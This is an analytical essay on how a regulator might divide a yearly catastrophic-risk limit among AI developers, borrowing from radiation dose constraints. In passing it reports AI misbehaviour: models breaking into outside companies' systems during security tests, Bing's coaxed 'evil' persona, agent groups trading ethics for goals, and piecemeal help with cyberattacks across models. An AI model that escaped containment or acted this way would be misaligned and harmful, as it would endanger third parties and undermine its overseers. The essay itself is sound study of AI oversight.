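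Exempt radiation sources give a person about 0.01 mSv a year, or 1% of the public limit. For AI, 1% of the limit is a risk of 1 in a million a year, so 100 exempt developers at that level would use the entire limit. If the regulator set aside half the newcomers' reserve for all exempt developers, 500 of them could average a risk of 1 in 100 million a year each (own calculations). The regulator would have to estimate their combined risk from time to time, even if it never inspected most of them.

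In practice, regulators identify small developers by how much computing they use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that 10²⁶ calculations in training has become a standard threshold for closer scrutiny. It predicts that the threshold will rise over time so that the rules cover only a few frontier systems. Only a few companies can train models with that much computing, and they do so once or twice a year, so the burden on the rest of the industry stays low.

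This makes sense for choosing which developers to examine, but a rising threshold tracks how a model ranks against others, not how dangerous it is. If the threshold rose from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would become exempt without becoming any safer. Efficient developers could also get more capability from less computing. Bornstein and Bedi describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the cost after American export rules restricted its access to chips. A small company might retrain a powerful open-weight model using very little computing of its own.

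A regulator could therefore use compute only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, and test smaller models for dangerous capabilities before exempting them. If a model has been retrained, the regulator should count the compute used to train the original model as well as the compute used to retrain it.

Revenue is a weaker guide. California's SB 53 is usually said to reserve its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, though this figure should be checked against the statute. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to meet reporting requirements, but a laboratory with rich investors and no revenue could still train a very dangerous model. Low revenue could therefore justify simpler reports or free testing, but not leaving a company's risk out of the total. The ICRP similarly suggests that smaller organisations may need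 more guidance in setting constraints.

### When a developer exceeds its share

If a developer predicts that a new model would take its risk above 2 in 100,000, it should change its plans before training or releasing the model. It might add safeguards, limit access or withdraw an older model to offset the new one's risk.

Suppose instead that tests after release put its risk at 2.5. As with a dose constraint, this would prompt a review of the developer's safeguards and of the share itself. The developer needn't be fined for an honest error in prediction, but should be fined for hiding test results.

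Regulators have less room to tolerate breaches of a constraint with AI than with radiation. A plant that exceeds its constraint usually leaves its neighbours well below the public limit. If four of the five AI developers each used their full share of 2, a fifth that used 2.5 would push the total over the limit. With shares of 1.8 and an unused reserve, the same developer at 2.5 would bring the total to 9.7, which is still under the limit (own calculations). A regulator that wants to treat a developer constraint as a trigger for review must leave such a margin. Without one, it must enforce each share as strictly as the total.

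The developer also has fewer remedies if it has published a model's weights. It can restrict a model on its own servers within hours, but once the weights are public, it can only help people defend themselves against the model and reduce the risk from its other models.

#### Going below the share

A developer that stays within its share should still reduce its risk when the cost is reasonable. Suppose the catastrophe would do $1 trillion in damage. A safeguard that cuts the yearly risk from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000 prevents an expected $10 million of damage a year. The developer should adopt it if it costs $5 million a year, but not if it costs $50 million (own calculations). If the catastrophe could include human extinction, the benefit would be far larger and much harder to price.

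Trading works against this duty because if the developer sells its unused allowance, another company can use it, and the total risk does not fall. The regulator could cancel half of any allowance sold, so that each sale would lower the effective limit (own suggestion).

Optimisation alone is unlikely to be enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports experts' estimates for a future in which companies and governments adopt cost-effective measures. The experts expected all 24 risks studied to become less severe, but still put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each. These estimates are opinions, and the experts may define catastrophe differently from a regulator. But if the estimates are even roughly right, reaching 1 in 10,000 would require measures that companies now consider too expensive.

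### Who adds up the shares

A regulator can't get the total just by adding up what companies report. Suppose each of the five developers reports 2 in 100,000, for a total of 10 in 100,000. An assessor who sees all the reports finds that two of them each counted 0.5 for the same criminal group, which would use only one model, so the total falls to 9.5. The assessor then finds that nobody reported a modified open-weight model, which adds 1 and brings the total to 10.5 (own example).

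That assessor would need detailed information from inside every company. Anterola and colleagues point out that outsiders can already test a model on a simulated network, but to judge how well a company restricts access, they would need to know how often customers evade identity checks and monitoring, how easily users can bypass the safeguards, and how well the company protects the model from theft. These details matter because, in one of their illustrative calculations, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access to keep added harm below $1 billion a year.

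No existing body divides a total risk limit among AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no established mechanism for checking developers' decisions to accept a risk before they release a model. Anterola and colleagues add that no current law lets anyone enforce a common threshold across companies. California can penalise developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but not for missing a shared standard. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU's code of practice or a successor to the Californian law might eventually make a common threshold enforceable.

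In September 2026, signatories to the White House accord committed to audits. That month, Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators would make each company's estimate more reliable because they could see test results, internal models and security problems that a visiting auditor might miss.

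However, an evaluator inside Anthropic doesn't learn what OpenAI's models can do, and evaluators at either company wouldn't know about a developer that had made no such promise. To produce a total, all the evaluators would have to use the same definition of catastrophe, the same period and the same method of estimating risk. They would then have to send their results to one office that could compare them and remove double counting. That office would also have to estimate the risk from foreign developers and from models with no responsible owner.

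The evaluators would also need legal protection. A company that admits an evaluator voluntarily may be able to end the arrangement when the findings become inconvenient. A law could give evaluators a right of access, have the regulator choose and pay them, and require them to report a breach even if the company objected.

Someone must also have the power to act on the total. In the example, the modified model adds 1 in 100,000 and nobody can recall it, just as nobody can undo the past discharges of the closed phosphate plant near Sellafield. The five developers would therefore have to cut their own combined risk from 9.5 to 9 in 100,000, or by about 5% each (own calculation). The regulator should set that rule in advance, because every developer will otherwise argue that another should make the cut.

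## When AI risks do not add like doses

Before an office compares the sum of five developers' risks with a limit, it has to know whether the true total could be higher than that sum. With radiation it could not, because under the linear no-threshold model each source adds the same risk whatever the others do. AI has no such model. Probability theory offers a weaker rule, which holds whether or not the developers' failures are linked:

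chance of at least one catastrophe ≤ sum of each developer's chance of causing one

A developer with a risk of 2 in 100,000 causes a catastrophe in two of 100,000 equally likely versions of next year. Five such developers cause catastrophes in ten versions if no two of them fail in the same version, and in fewer if some do. A regulator who keeps the sum of the developers' risks within 10 in 100,000 therefore also keeps the chance of at least one catastrophe within that limit, without having to find out how the failures are connected.

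### Linked failures

Links between the five developers' failures can't push the chance of at least one catastrophe above the cap. If the failures are independent, overlaps are so rare that the chance is almost exactly 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the failures always coincide, perhaps because all five models share a flaw, the chance is only 2 in 100,000 (own calculations).

Failures with a shared cause can make a single event much larger, as when one flood disables six reactors. A regulator with a stricter limit for larger catastrophes would have to check that limit separately, because it can't tell from the developers' shares of the total risk limit which failures would happen together.

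Adding up the individual probabilities is less useful when the risks are large. In Gan's racing scenario, three companies together run a 75% risk of catastrophe. He adds their hazards, meaning the rates at which a catastrophe might occur, then converts the total into a probability. Each company's hazard alone would give about 37%, and three times 37% is 111% (own calculation), which is useless to a regulator as a ceiling because no probability can exceed 100%.

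Forecasting provides some evidence of how closely AI failures are linked. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three developers, on 568 questions about future events. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors always moved together. Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture. Some answers may also have leaked into the training data.

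Copies of a single model share errors too. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies trading in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula is

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, here about 0.68. At that correlation, a hundred copies would be worth only about 1.5 forecasters (own calculation). The market of ten answered 67.6% of the questions correctly and one agent alone answered 70.2%, a gap within the margin of error.

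Jo (2026) cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models may agree simply because some questions are harder than others. If two models get every easy question right and every hard one wrong, they always agree, though neither depends on the other. The reason for the agreement makes little difference to a company that uses one developer's model to check another's, because the checker still fails where the other model fails. It matters more to a regulator who hopes that different training data would make models fail independently, because new data may not make a hard question easier.

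### Joint catastrophes

The sum rule works only if every possible catastrophe appears in at least one developer's account. Suppose a regulator defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, and a fault in software that all five developers use would make each developer's model cause 40 deaths. Each developer would report an accident below the threshold, but the five accidents together would kill 200 people. If the yearly chance of this is 3 in 10,000, and the developers' own shares add up to the limit of 1 in 10,000, the total is 4 in 10,000. This is four times the limit although every developer complies, because no developer's constraint covers the shared fault (own example).

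The accounts could miss deliberate attacks in the same way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that a well-behaved AI system may still help with a cyberattack through tasks that are each permissible on their own, such as interpreting logs or adapting existing code. An attacker could get help with each task from a different company's model, so no company would see the whole plan.

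Joint risk may also grow faster than the number of developers. Five developers form 10 pairs, and if each pair carried a joint risk of 3 in 100,000, the total would be 3 in 10,000. Ten developers form 45 pairs, and the total would be 13.5 in 10,000 (own calculations). Dividing the limit into smaller shares would not change this growth.

#### Research on interacting agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, and agents from different companies increasingly interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict between agents with different goals and from collusion. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "lack of system-level safety" as a separate risk. Agents that are safe individually may cause harm together because nobody foresaw that they would interact,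 or because a known interaction unfolds in an unexpected way. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that beyond a certain point, correcting individual agents no longer restores the group's stability.

These arguments are mainly about what could happen, though experiments give them some support. According to *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), populations of agents can develop shared conventions and collective biases without anyone directing them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes research in which organisations of several agents met business goals better but did worse on ethical criteria. It concedes that none of the studies it reviews established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The results therefore show that ordinary safety training of individual agents may not be enough, but not that perfectly safe agents become dangerous together.

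*Avalon-M1* (2026) is evidence on the other side. Its developers trained a model by rewarding the whole group, which might be expected to encourage harmful teamwork. In their tests, no agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But the developers were testing their own model, which was less capable than the leading ones. They also warn that groups that perform better as they grow may have a reason to seize resources.

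Examples outside the laboratory have been mild so far. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe how users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into an "evil" persona in 2023 and posted the results online. The chatbot picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. They report that no such anomaly has lasted long or caused catastrophic losses, and they consider it too early to estimate how often serious ones will occur. The Bing case also involved only one company's model, so a regulator could have counted it against Microsoft. The accounts would miss a harm only if it required systems from several companies.

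### Competition between developers

Developers can also raise each other's risk by racing, even if their models never interact. The sum rule still holds, but only if each developer's risk estimate accounts for the others racing. An estimate made before a competitor sped up may be too low.

In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. For these cases, Gan assumes that an extra company adds no risk if everyone's speed stays the same, so the whole increase comes from companies racing harder when they have more rivals. A regulator who gave a new company a share of the risk cap without revising the existing companies' risk estimates would miss this increase.

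In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would hold back without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. They compare two strategies, racing and restraint. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, both are stable when it is moderate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

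A risk that is "low" for the firms may be very high for the public. Suppose their profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both kept pace with safety research. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant once the firms are ahead of safety, both do better by racing as long as the risk of disaster is below 5% a year (own calculation). That is 500 times a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Since each firm counts only its own profits, a regulator can't assume that firms will stay within the limit out of fear of disaster.

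Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such a race. In each of 172 pairs, both players repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more immediately. Unsafe moves raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

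The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was higher, and that attitudes to risk would explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In later, exploratory analyses, they found that players copied their opponents. The odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one (converted here from their regression result). Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

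In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. An AI catastrophe would also hurt competitors and the public, so the experiment is an imperfect guide to how AI companies behave. If companies do copy each other, one developer that exceeds its constraint may lead others to take more risk. The regulator should then reassess every developer, not only the one that exceeded its constraint.

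### Shared evaluation errors

An error in one developer's risk estimate distorts the total less than the same error in a method that all developers use. Suppose five developers each report a risk of 2 in 100,000, for a total of 10 in 100,000. If one figure is ten times too low and the other four are accurate, the true total is 28 in 100,000. If all five rely on the same method and it understates risk tenfold, the true total is 100 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000 (own calculations).

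The fivefold rise in the estimated cancer risk per unit of dose by 1990 likewise made every plant's old risk figure too low at once. But radiation regulators could still measure doses, so they could correct all the figures with one new coefficient. An AI regulator that lost confidence in its only method would have no measurement equivalent to dose from which to recalculate its risk figures.

Using several methods to estimate risk helps, even if none is better than the others. Suppose each method has a 20% chance of understating risk tenfold. With one shared method, there is a 20% chance that the true total is ten times the reported one. With five unrelated methods, that chance falls to about 3 in 10,000, although the chance that at least one method is wrong rises to 67% (own calculations). The average error is the same in both cases, but conflicting estimates for the same model give an assessor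 a reason to investigate.

#### One contractor, four developers

Events in 2026 showed that AI developers already share sources of failure. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside company's service during a security test (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). In September, Google disclosed a similar incident affecting three companies (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies*). Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar disclosures. The same contractor, Irregular, had run the tests, and a setup error had left models connected to the internet. Irregular confirmed that all four disclosures concerned one issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

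Much of the trouble had one cause, but someone counting announcements would have seen four companies each lose control of a model. For some time outsiders could not tell how many companies it had affected. In early August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the contractor, Irregular, had declined to say whether the error affected other clients.

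The incidents are evidence that developers depend on the same supplier, but not that the supplier understated anyone's risk. An understated risk would be harder to notice because nobody's systems would be broken into. Rare errors are also hard for one company to find. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a developer that reviewed 1,000 of its own runs would have at least a 90% chance of finding none (own calculation). Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database of incidents and expect that governments will have to require some disclosures, because companies won't volunteer embarrassing near misses.

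OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four have largely different tasks. Apollo Research, for example, will look for models that covertly work against their developers, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Having four evaluators protects against one evaluator's mistake only where at least two check the same thing. If other developers hire the same four and accept the same methods, the evaluators' errors will still affect the whole industry.

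### Developers that lower the total

Some developers may reduce the risk from other developers' models. Suppose developer A sells software that repairs security flaws, which makes attacks using the other four developers' models less likely to succeed. The risk from each of those four developers falls from 2 to 1.5 in 100,000, and the total for all five falls from 10 to 8. A asks for a credit of 2, which would raise its own share to 4.

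If the regulator agrees and A uses the credit, the total returns to 10, so A gains but the public is no safer than before. The other four developers' shares are still 2, so they can also use the room that A's software gave them. If they do, the total rises to 12 (own example), because the regulator has let both A and its competitors use the same reduction.

The ICRP considers benefit under justification, separately from dose, so curing patients does not entitle a hospital to exceed the public limit. A could argue that everyone benefits from its software, and that the ICRP has a higher band of constraints for people who benefit from their exposure situation. Although subtracting A's benefit from its harm makes more sense than subtracting electricity or a cure from a dose, because both are measured as risk, a credit would count the benefit twice, since the total already includes lower estimates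 for the other developers.

Credits would also be hard to calculate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that spending on safety is difficult to separate from spending on a better product. A company that makes its model more reliable might claim credit for work it would have done anyway to win customers. The paper also argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes because it gives them little competitive advantage. That is a good reason to reward such research, but a government could do so with grants or prizes and leave the developer's risk allowance unchanged.

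Competitors may also undo part of the benefit. In Gan's model, if each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same speed. But racing companies respond by speeding up, so the risk falls only to 66%. The effect of one company slowing down on its own is also uncertain. Its rivals may slow down too if the commercial prize is large enough compared with what they would keep without winning it, but they speed up if the prize is smaller.

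Gan finds that the total risk would also fall if every company published its capability research immediately. No company could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. He considers only the risk of losing control of AI, so the result leaves out criminals who might use the published findings. The effect would be weaker if companies delayed publication or kept some research private.

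The case for flexibility is strongest when a developer's defensive work needs a more dangerous model. If A's risk rose to 3 but the other four developers' risk fell to 1 each, the total would fall from 10 to 7. A strict constraint of 2 per developer would block the project and keep the total at 10 (own example). A regulator could grant A an exception after the reduction had shown up in independent estimates, and lower the other developers' shares at the same time so that they couldn't use up the reduction.

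### Possible repairs

#### A reserve for joint risks

A regulator could reserve part of the limit for catastrophes that involve several developers. If it reserved 4 in 100,000 out of a limit of 10 in 100,000, each of the five developers would have 1.2 in 100,000. The reserve would count joint risk toward the total but wouldn't reduce that risk. In the earlier example, joint risk alone was 30 in 100,000, three times the limit, so no reserve could cover it.

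Assigning the joint risk to developers also causes problems. If each of the five had to count the full joint risk of 30 in 100,000, their accounts would add up to 160 in 100,000 instead of the true total of 40. Splitting the joint risk equally would add 6 to each account and give the right total (own calculations), but no developer could reduce its part alone. A reserve therefore needs an owner with the power to order joint measures, and the office that adds up the shares is the obvious candidate.

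That office would need its own tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling the agents as companies will deploy them and letting them interact over many rounds, because joint failures take time to develop. If five developers had four models each, there would be 160 pairs of models from different developers (own calculation), so testers would have to start with the most common combinations.

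Insurers have the same difficulty with losses that strike many customers at once. Trout and colleagues say that insurers now exclude such losses and limit payouts to tens of millions of dollars. They suggest a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, with governments covering the largest losses. Many in Trout's group work for insurers, which would profit from a bigger insurance market. A mutual would still give each developer a financial reason to look for risks they share, though it would pay only after the harm and could not compensate anyone for extinction.

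#### Limits on shared components

The AI industry relies on few suppliers. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, and three cloud providers supply roughly 60% of the computing infrastructure. A regulator could adopt the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and require a backup from another supplier wherever a single failure could cause one. Many companies that build on these models already keep such backups.

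This would make disasters smaller but might not make them rarer. In the example of five developers, separating failures that used to coincide would raise the chance of at least one catastrophe from 2 to 10 in 100,000. The case for limits is stronger for evaluation, because a shared error there can let risk exceed the cap without anyone noticing. A regulator could require two unrelated methods for each developer and let no single method determine more than two of the five estimates (own suggestion). The main drawback is that good evaluators are scarce, and a second opinion from a poor one may add little.

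#### A tighter total

Smaller shares reduce joint risk only if that risk depends on how safe each developer is. If joint catastrophes require two developers to fail independently, halving each developer's risk would cut the joint risk to a quarter and the total from 4 to 1.25 in 10,000. To bring the total down to 1 in 10,000, the regulator would have to cut every share from 2 to about 0.87 in 100,000. If joint risk depends instead on how many agents interact, eliminating the developers' own risks would still leave a total of 3 in 10,000 (own calculations).

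A tighter total provides a safety margin against evaluation errors. If every estimate might be ten times too low, shares of 0.2 in 100,000 would keep the true total within the limit. The regulator would have to guess the size of the error, and the margin would restrict careful developers as much as careless ones. A company using a method that can't detect a danger could also report a lower figure without becoming any safer. Still, a margin is the only one of these remedies that a regulator could apply immediately, and the regulator could relax it as joint tests and independent methods produced results.
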